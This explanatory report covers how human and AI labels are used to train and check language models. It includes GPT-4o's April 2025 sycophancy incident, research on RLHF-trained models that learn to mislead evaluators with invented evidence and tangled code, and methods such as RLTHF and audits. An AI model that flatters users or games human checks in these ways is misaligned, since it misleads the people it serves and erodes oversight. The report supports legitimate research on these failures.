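The main comparison has limits too. Task quality is the only checkable criterion, so something else about it could explain its better result. The paper classes hallucinations as subjective, but whether a claim has support is largely a factual question, and some of the human disagreement may come from raters who missed errors. Linguistic acceptability may depend as much on knowledge of a language as on taste. The size of the problem also varied by language. In Bengali, the judges agreed with one another much more than with people, while in Telugu there was almost no difference.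 The six-judge safety study found that verdicts on regulated advice could change when only the language changed.

The study gives good evidence that agreement among AI judges cannot replace checking their judgments against people's. Its evidence that AI judges fail because a question is a matter of taste is weaker. Newer judges may also do better.

### What a human label is for

Better AI judges will be enough if the only problem is that current ones predict people's judgments badly. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that it also matters why a developer asks people for labels, and he distinguishes three roles those labels can play.

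Under the extension model, labellers apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. InstructGPT fits this model, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreement with its researchers.

Under the evidence model, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know. The label may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's first crowdworker dataset under this model because the company let workers interpret helpfulness and harm largely for themselves.

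Under the authority model, labellers have some right to decide how the system behaves. The designers have a reason to follow their decision because of who made it, whether or not it matches any independent standard. Coyne thinks a lone labeller has no such right, but that a group, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to accept their decisions.

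| Role of the label | Whom to recruit | How to treat a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | As noise around the designers' view |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | As a sign that some labellers are wrong |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As the finding itself |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a dispute for a fair procedure to settle |

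What counts as a good dataset depends on the labellers' role. High agreement is reassuring when labellers report facts or apply company policy, but it is the wrong test when they represent a divided public. Even when labellers have the authority to decide on the public's behalf, recording only the winning answer is sometimes legitimate. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disputes, particularly when people who lose one vote have a chance to win others, though some philosophers doubt that it binds a permanent minority.

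He recommends separate labelling processes for separate questions. Tone can follow the designers' preferences, since they have a legitimate interest in how their product communicates. Questions about medication doses need knowledgeable labellers, and questions about offensiveness need evidence of community standards. He recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election. That choice is open to challenge, because a vote can't change who won. He replies that deciding whether to answer still raises a question of democratic legitimacy, even when the answer is a fact.

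Harm is harder to classify. Someone who thinks harmfulness is objective will want expert evidence, while someone who thinks communities define it will want a survey. The choice of labellers therefore depends on a philosophical disagreement that more labelling cannot settle.

### A perfect predictor of people's choices

Suppose an AI model could predict without error which of two answers any given person would choose. Coyne's paper doesn't consider this case, but his definitions suggest what would follow.

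If extended, the predictor could replace labellers entirely. A developer would have it predict the designers' own choices, and these predictions would be better than contractors' labels because contractors only approximate what the designers want.

A predicted label is exactly as good evidence about facts as the real one, so the predictor could again replace people. But it would also reproduce their mistakes, including a preference for fluent wrong answers. A developer would do better with a judge that gets the facts right, or with a reference answer that an expert has checked.

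The predictor would be an ideal opinion poll. It could cover the whole population instead of a sample, and report both the 60–40 split and who is on each side. A real predictor would need regular checks against people, since opinions change. The judges in the Indian-language study were far less accurate than this, but future models could close the gap.

If people should be consulted because they have the authority to decide, an accurate prediction of their judgments may not be enough. Even an infallible election forecast would not give the winner the right to take office, because voters confer that right by voting. Similarly, a company that predicts the public's choice learns what the public would decide, but the company still makes the decision itself. People who take part can also reject the question, ask for another option or withdraw their support, whereas a predictor only outputs answers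 to its operator's questions.

A serious objection to this is that if the prediction is perfect, every user gets the same model as they would after a real vote, so it is hard to say who has lost anything. Whether the objection succeeds depends on where authority comes from. Coyne lists several grounds that philosophers have proposed, including consent, fairness, democratic representation and the achievement of good ends. People who base authority on consent or representation have reason to insist on a real vote, while those who care only about good ends have little.

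A representative panel of the public could also authorise the predictor to decide routine cases, while reviewing its decisions and keeping the power to withdraw permission. Coyne describes something close to this in Collective Constitutional AI, where an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles and a model applies them. On his reading, the model extends that group's judgment instead of the company's. People would remain essential, but they would choose and review principles instead of labelling thousands of pairs.

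None of this gives today's contractors a special claim to the work. The contractors OpenAI screened for InstructGPT were not a representative sample of the public, and OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by their choices, so replacing them with an accurate AI judge would take no authority away from the public. Coyne warns that if a company describes such workers as independent voices but still selects and overrules them, it can appear to share responsibility that it has kept.

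A more representative group of labellers would meet only part of the requirement. PRISM includes samples matched to the UK and US censuses, but its participants as a whole speak English and are disproportionately White, Western and educated. They were also research participants, and no developer was obliged to follow their ratings. For their choices to carry authority in Coyne's sense, a company would have to agree in advance to follow them, even when it preferred the other answer.

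## Where human labels are unreliable

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its labels with human labels, which works only if the human labels are correct. Even conscientious labellers sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, or approve a wrong answer because they had no time to find the mistake. Less conscientious labellers click at random, choose the worse answer on purpose or secretly ask an AI model to do the work.

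### Preferring what pleases

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with their beliefs at the expense of the truth. Suppose a nervous presenter shows a chatbot a slide saying that sales doubled, from 40 units to 60. One reply praises the slide as clear and confident, while the other points out that sales rose by only 50%. If the presenter labels this pair, they may well choose the praise, and the label will look like any other preference label.

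*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that, in existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, so a reward model trained on such labels doesn't necessarily fix the mistake. All five AI assistants in the study were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task.

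*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, though many pairs were tied and the size of the gap varied between datasets. It examined Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, the Community Alignment dataset, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. The grading accounted for whether the user's claim was valid, and the gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. The paper also cites an analysis of four datasets that found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

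Rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right could still teach it sycophancy. If most users who state a belief are right, careful labellers will mostly choose the answer that agrees. A reward model that can't check the belief may learn to reward agreement itself, and then give a high score to praise for the mistaken sales slide. The labellers have made no mistakes, so hiring better ones wouldn't help. The developer would need more pairs in which the user is wrong.

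Lambert considers sycophancy harder to detect and reduce during training than a preference for long answers. Sycophancy often reflects human tendencies that nobody thinks to cover in the labelling instructions. He also warns of prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the label. For example, an opening compliment might outweigh a later error.

Having someone other than the prompt's writer label the answers might reduce the bias towards answers that flatter the writer. Lambert lists this as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman. Another person has little reason to enjoy praise for the writer's work, but may misunderstand what the writer wanted. This is also impractical for longer conversations, because the next message usually depends on which reply the labeller chose, so the writer would have to wait for each label before continuing.

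### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had separately tested changes to how it used user feedback, memory and fresher data, then combined them in the April 2025 update. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

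Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights, but made-up numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the correction of the sales slide scores 1 point above the praise on the primary signal, while the praise scores 1.5 points above the correction on the thumbs signal. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on the thumbs signal, the correction wins by 0.5 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5). With the weight split equally, the praise wins by 0.25 points, so the model's behaviour would change even though every label stayed the same.

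Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product in live use. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it, but the release process did not include a test for it.

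OpenAI gave the favourable measurements more weight than a few testers' unease, mainly because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

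Both the new reward signal and the A/B test relied on what users liked at the time, so the test was poorly suited to catching a fault the signal had helped to cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But it called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed.

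The episode is stronger evidence against user clicks than against human judgment in general. Users rated replies to their own messages, without guidelines or training. The expert testers, who knew OpenAI's rules for the model and spent a long time with it, came closest to noticing the problem.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, allow concerns about behaviour to block a release, pay more attention to hands-on testing, and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Restoring the old model dealt with the immediate problem, but the two statements describe the other measures as plans and give no results for them.

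### Project Lily

OpenAI has since paid hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media. The aims include making the chatbot less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human. The report draws on leaked internal documents and an anonymous worker, though OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can reach reviewers despite its attempts to remove them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

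IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the investigation, reports that reviewers write down what the user was trying to do, then rate several replies from one to seven. They also see a summary of the user's past interactions, which may give them some of the context a stranger would lack, but reduces the user's privacy. Someone other than the person who wrote the prompt therefore rates the replies, as in the remedy Lambert mentions.

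According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Project Lily reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. A reviewer might mark down empty praise for the sales slide but pass a polished reply that contains a less obvious error. One reviewer said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If so, two careful reviewers could rate the same reply differently because they had learned different versions of the rules.

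### Failing to see errors

A labeller who cares only about accuracy can still approve a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

For each reading question, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned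 more money for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests. This was meant to imitate human checking, since people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Verdicts from the two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people.

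| Task and reward | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong human verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

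The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People approved more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the second row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

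The reading model had learned to use invented or selectively chosen evidence more effectively. Before training, people noticed that some of its arguments contradicted themselves or included irrelevant quotations. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so people relied more on running a few tests. One of its programs passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version, but it passed every test the human judge wrote.

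Wen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on whether its answers were correct. Its answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. But this method requires known answers, so it works only on the tasks that least need human preference labels. The second was a detector that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

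### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The training program cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could take in about 4,000. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story.

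The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so training could reward little besides plausible arguments. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, each of the resulting models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer base model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed close to 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

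The replication covers one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the remaining 28% of wrong answers unusually convincing. In the programming tasks, the training software had cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect there.

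Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate labellers who have no time to read it. The second point has some merit because real labellers are often rushed, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. Wen and colleagues accept that frontier developers may have enough computing power to avoid this.

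The critique does not overturn the finding that people approve persuasive wrong answers, since the judges in the original study had the passage in front of them and still approved many. The evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to write such answers is much weaker, especially on reading tasks. Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is real. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' labels.

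### Careless and hostile labellers

Some labellers don't try to choose the better answer. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for various AI companies said they either rated answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The article does not say that this person worked on OpenAI's models. It is one anonymous worker's claim about their own conduct, so it shows that sabotage is possible but not how common it is.

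In a large project, one saboteur has little effect on the overall accuracy of the labels. If honest labellers are right on 75% of pairs, an equally skilled saboteur who reverses every choice is right on 25%. With one saboteur among 20 labellers, the share of correct labels falls only from 75% to 72.5%. The damage would also be hard to see in the finished reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* found that reward model accuracy barely fell even when a tenth of the labels were reversed.

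One person can do much more harm on a small project than on a large one. Suppose three specialists label each pair and the majority decides. If all three are honest and err independently, the majority is wrong on 16% of pairs. If one of them chooses at random, it is wrong on 25%, and if one deliberately picks the answer they think is worse, it is wrong on 34%. Expert saboteurs do more harm because they recognise the better answer more often and so reject it more reliably. A few hostile specialists in a rare language or a narrow branch of medicine could therefore do more damage than dozens of hostile workers rating everyday chat.

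Developers can check for random clickers and saboteurs by giving workers some pairs that already have reference labels. Random clickers will match the reference about half the time, and competent saboteurs less often. But a saboteur who knows about the check can label correctly any pairs that look like tests, and on questions of taste a low score may only mean that the worker has unusual preferences.

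### Labels secretly made with AI

OpenAI's contractors are also supposed to work without AI. Cox obtained an internal document that bans people who review other contractors' work from using AI, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. Three contractors confirmed the ban. Two said that people had lost work for using AI, and one of them said this happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

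Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which supplies workers for AI training. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Otherwise the report relies on internal documents and anonymous workers. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Counting dismissals would not measure how many people use AI, because it would leave out those who were never caught.

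The document forbids AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so reviewers have to judge for themselves whether a contractor used AI. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI models and suspiciously fast work. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern and not tell the contractor what made them suspicious. Most of these clues appear in written comments. A contractor who asks a model which answer is better and then clicks on it leaves no writing to examine, and can wait before clicking to avoid seeming too fast. Using AI to tidy up a comment is less serious, since the person may still have chosen the rating.

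Checks on agreement can make the problem worse. The table shows what would happen if honest labellers were right on 75% of pairs and an AI judge on 92%, and their errors were independent.

| Labeller | Correct labels | Agreement with an honest colleague | Correct on pairs the AI judge gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the worse answer | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
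| Copies the AI judge | 92% | 71% | 0% |

A developer who ranked these workers by agreement with an honest colleague would put the copier first, and the copier's labels are the most accurate of the four. The harm is that the developer has paid human prices for labels it could have produced for less than a cent each, and now wrongly believes that a person has confirmed the AI judge's verdicts. On a question of taste, the copied label also records a human preference that nobody expressed.

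As the last column suggests, a better check is to plant pairs that the developer knows the AI judge gets wrong. An honest labeller would get most of these right, while one who copies the judge would get them all wrong. The check depends on careful human labels from people the developer trusts, and it works less well if the labeller copies from a different model.

Secret copying does the most damage in a hybrid scheme, where an AI judge labels most of the data and people check a sample. Suppose the judge is wrong on 8% of pairs. If the checkers are always right, the developer will measure an error rate of 8%, but if they copy the same judge on 40% of pairs, the measured rate falls to 4.8%. The judge has not improved, but it now appears to need less human checking. Taking a majority vote of three people on each pair barely helps. If each person independently copies 40% of the time, at least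 two of the three will copy on 35% of pairs, and the vote will repeat the judge's mistakes on those pairs.

A checker who uses a different AI model still isn't independent. At the error rates and correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for three frontier judges, a second AI judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, and the developer would record its verdicts as human labels. Sending people only the hardest pairs could make them more tempted to copy an AI model's answers, because those pairs take the longest to judge. An AI model's advice is also least reliable on those pairs.

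## Choosing which items people should label or check

Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and gets 8% of them wrong, and the developer can afford 7,000 human labels to correct errors. The developer can reserve a whole category, such as safety prompts, for people. It can send people the pairs where the judge is least confident (routing), or have them check pairs drawn at random (auditing). It can also give them an AI critic's comments as they judge each pair.

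### Where 7,000 human labels do most good

The table compares three ways of choosing the pairs, using invented error rates. In this example, 7,000 of the pairs come from safety prompts, and the judge is wrong on 20% of them. It is wrong on 40% of the 7,000 pairs where its confidence is lowest.

| Pairs that people label | Judge's mistakes among them | Mistakes left if people are always right | Mistakes left if people are right 75% of the time |
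|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 7,000 at random | 560 | 7,440 | 9,190 |
| All 7,000 safety prompts | 1,400 | 6,600 | 8,350 |
| The 7,000 least certain | 2,800 | 5,200 | 6,950 |

If people are right 75% of the time, their labels improve the data only where the judge is wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. In the other two cases, the developer pays $35,000, at $5 a label, for labels that make the data worse. So a difficult pair is worth sending to a person only if the person is more likely than the judge to get it right. The last row probably overstates the benefit of human labels, because people also tend to make more mistakes on hard pairs.

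Dividing items between people and AI judges by fixed category is the easiest method to run. The developer can write guidelines and hire specialists for each category in advance, and the method doesn't depend on the judge detecting its own errors. But broad categories mix easy and hard items. AI judges match people well on overtly harmful requests and less well on regulated advice, so a rule that sends all safety prompts to people uses many human labels on items the judge already handles reliably. The developer also needs a way to sort prompts into categories, and a disguised request can end up in the wrong one.

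### RLTHF step by step

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, describes a method developed at Microsoft for finding the pairs that an AI judge has probably mislabelled. The method looks for labels that conflict with the pattern in the judge's other labels.

1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair from a description of the task and some criteria.
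2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in every pair. The researchers subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and rank the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label, and a negative gap means that it prefers the other answer.
4. The researchers flip the most contradictory labels without asking anyone. They set the cut-off by finding where the gaps level off near the top of the ranking and taking the same value with a minus sign. If the bend is at +3, they flip every label with a gap below −3.
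5. People label the next band of pairs, starting just above the cut-off.
6. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, repeating each one four times so that the AI labels do not swamp it. They add the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking and leave out those closest to the doubtful band. Then they rank the pairs again and repeat the cycle.

Suppose GPT-4o prefers the warm reply to a nervous user in almost every pair but picks the brisk reply for the panicking presenter. The reward model will have learned to score warmth highly, so it will score the brisk reply below the warm one, giving this pair a negative gap. The researchers flip the label or ask a person, depending on the size of the gap.

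They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. They then used the final reward model to label the rest. Human labels covered 6% of one full dataset and 7% of the other, or about a quarter of the pairs used in the cycle.

| Measure | Anthropic's helpfulness and harm data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o | 74.7% | 78.8% |
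| Accuracy of the reward model after the cycle | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate after training on GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with as many human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate with RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with "human" labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates measure how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to those from the starting model. Based on these win rates, Xu and colleagues say the method matches fully human labelling with 6–7% of the human work, and does slightly better in the final training.

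The comparison with random labels doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs. In a separate test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the full method raised accuracy on the Anthropic data from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. When the researchers didn't repeat the human labels to give them extra weight or leave out doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, although people still labelled targeted pairs. The random baseline, as the researchers describe it, also lacked both steps. A fairer baseline would have given randomly chosen human labels the same extra weight.

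### Whose labels counted as the truth

Whenever the method required a human label, the researchers took it from the existing dataset instead of asking a person. They had altered those labels beforehand by training a reward model on the original human labels, then flipping every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in the Anthropic data and 20% in the summary data. The researchers treated the altered labels as correct throughout the experiment.

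Their reason was that both datasets contain many human mistakes, which are concentrated in the same part of the ranking as the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. They also checked that flipping helped. The model trained on the flipped Anthropic labels won 55.7% of comparisons against the starting model, while one trained on the original human labels won 51.0%. On summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%.

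But this makes the test easier in two ways. A reward model had already made the labels fit a pattern that reward models can learn, so they should be unusually easy for another reward model to reproduce. The imaginary labellers also never made a mistake by the experiment's standard, even on the hardest pairs. Real labellers might be right on only 60% or 70% of those pairs, and step 6 would then repeat each of their mistakes four times. The experiment is good evidence that a small number of consistent corrections can spread through a dataset, but weak evidence that 7% of ordinary human labels can replace the rest.

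### Trust or Escalate

A developer can also use the judge's own confidence to decide which labels to keep, provided that confidence reflects how often the judge agrees with people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo's confidence in chat comparisons differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, usually because it was too confident.

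They therefore estimated confidence by simulating several annotators. They prompted the judge five times, each time with example labels representing a different person's choices, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This method cut the average error from 22 points to about 10. Most of the improvement may have come from varying the prompt, since examples with randomly assigned labels cut the error to 11.

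The developer then needs a threshold above which to accept the judge's label. Jung and colleagues took about 500 pairs with human labels, called the calibration set, and started with a very strict threshold, which they lowered in steps. At each step they counted how often people disagreed with the judge's labels above the threshold, and calculated an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. They stopped when this limit rose above the target.

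Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement and 200 calibration pairs lie above the current threshold. If people disagree with the labels on 12 of them, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. If they disagree with 16, the observed rate is 8% but the upper limit is about 11%, which is above the target, so the search stops.

Pairs below the confidence threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold. Jung and colleagues started with the small model Mistral-7B, escalated to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4-turbo, and gave no label when GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low. The method guarantees that in at least 90% of calibrations, the accepted labels will agree with people at or above the target rate. It met its target in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of each dataset. On summaries, accepting GPT-4-turbo's label whenever its reported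 confidence reached 90% met a 90% agreement target only 42% of the time.

The method labelled 56% of the summary pairs at a 90% target and 63% of Chatbot Arena pairs at an 85% target. The paper doesn't send the rest to people, but a developer who wanted every pair labelled would have to, and would need far more human labels than the 7% in RLTHF.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the pairs the judge will label. Training breaks this assumption because the model's answers change with each round. The method still worked when the calibration answers and test answers came from different models, but none of those models had been trained against the judge.

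The guarantee also covers only average agreement with the human majority. A judge could meet a 90% target while getting an entire small category wrong. If most people who labeled the calibration set preferred flattery, the judge would have to choose the flattering answer to agree with them.

### Uncertain, or divided

An AI judge can be uncertain because it can't predict which response people prefer, or because it predicts that they will disagree. Disagreement accounted for part of the uncertainty in Jung and colleagues' study. On average, 82% of human labellers sided with the majority on the pairs that the judges declined to label, compared with 90% on the pairs they accepted. One more human label adds little if the developer already knows that opinion is split 60–40.

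*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tries to separate uncertainty caused by divided opinion from uncertainty caused by too few votes. The method counts the judge's prediction of how opinion divides as a certain number of human votes, then adds the real votes already collected. It treats an item with many evenly split votes as divided and an item with few votes as unknown, and experts label the unknown items first.

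He tested the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, on descriptions of 500 three-sided dice. Its stated confidence in its predictions of the rolls was almost useless. With no information about a die, its stated confidence was 91%. With a weak hint, its predictions were about as inaccurate, but its stated confidence was 0.4%. With a strong description, its predictions were almost exactly right, but its stated confidence was 15%.

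On 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error per expert label than choosing by total uncertainty. But picking the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well. Neither ranking by label count nor this part of Lail's method works on a dataset that has no human labels yet.

### Confident mistakes

More seriously, routing by uncertainty misses mistakes the judge makes confidently. If a judge consistently prefers padded answers, it may be as confident about those pairs as about any others. The developer then uses its human labels on other pairs and leaves the systematic errors in the training data, although these do the most damage during optimisation.

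RLTHF could make such a bias worse. If GPT-4o usually picks the padded answer, the reward model learns to score padding highly, and pairs where GPT-4o chose the padded answer rise to the top of the ranking, where labels appear reliable. The contradictory labels at the bottom would include pairs where GPT-4o correctly chose the concise answer, and step 4 would flip them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs for the Anthropic dataset. That is enough to reveal that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task. But if a bias affected one confident label in 20, people would disagree with about five of every 100 labels they checked, which could easily be mistaken for human error.

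Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often another AI judge catches a confident mistake. They studied Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two cheap models that return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. These models look well suited to judging items first and sending uncertain cases to a larger model. They were compared with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 rubric judgments that people had also made.

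| First judge | Larger judges' verdicts repeating its most confident errors | Expected if errors were independent | Largest gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% | 2.7 points |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% | 1.7 points |

The gains are relative to the best single judge, and they are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds knowing the correct answers. More expensive models did no better as the second judge. Two AI judges rarely disagree about these errors, so disagreement between them would also be a poor way to find them.

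Confidence still ranked both models' errors on most of the graded scales, and escalating saved money. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found that Jev's confidence usually locates its errors, but it also notes that escalation can't fix an error that both judges make. Some of the confident errors may also be differences in marking convention. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three larger judges gave lower scores on average than people did, perhaps because nobody had told them how strictly to mark.

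These experiments escalated to another AI model. A person might correct more of the uncertain cases, but the confident errors would never reach them.

### Random audits

An audit finds mistakes among the labels the judge gave with high confidence because it samples those pairs too. In the earlier example, people relabelled the 7,000 least certain pairs, which left 5,200 mistakes among the other 93,000. If people check a 1% sample of those 93,000 (930 pairs, at a cost of $4,650), they should find about 52 mistakes. Each sampled pair represents 100 pairs, so the developer can estimate that about 5,200 labels are wrong, give or take roughly 1,400.

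The audit labels have to be much more accurate than ordinary ones. If the auditors were right only 75% of the time, they would disagree with the judge on about 259 of the 930 pairs, and the developer would conclude that nearly 26,000 labels were wrong. Auditing requires a small set of reference labels from people who have time to check facts and discuss disagreements.

The same audit can measure a particular bias. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the longer answer is really better. The judge could label every pair, but it may favour length. People could label a sample, but a small sample is imprecise. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two:

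estimate = judge's average on unaudited pairs + (people's average − judge's average, both on audited pairs)

Say that people audit 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs.

| Pairs | Judge prefers the longer answer | People prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 unaudited | 64% | Unknown |
| 1,000 audited | 66% | 55% |

The estimate is 64% + (55% − 66%), or 53%. The judge favours length by about 11 points, and the formula subtracts that bias. It also corrects for chance in the sample. The audited pairs included slightly too many where the longer answer looked better, so the people's 55% was probably a little high.

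If the judge and the people disagreed on 130 of the 1,000 pairs, the estimate has a margin of error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.1 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have had to label about 2,060 pairs to get the same margin of error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' method makes no assumptions about how good the judge is, but a bad enough judge adds more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight that depends on how well they correlate with people's. In this example the best weight is about 0.78. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, the weight would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

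A developer can combine auditing with routing by giving every item some chance of a human label and suspicious items a higher chance. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this design to check whether an updated model has become worse than its predecessor. If the developer sets each item's chance before seeing its label, a stale or biased judge wastes labels on the wrong items but can't invalidate the result. To calculate an overall error rate, the developer has to weight each labeled item by one divided by its chance of being labeled. Otherwise suspicious items would be overrepresented and make the judge look worse than it is.

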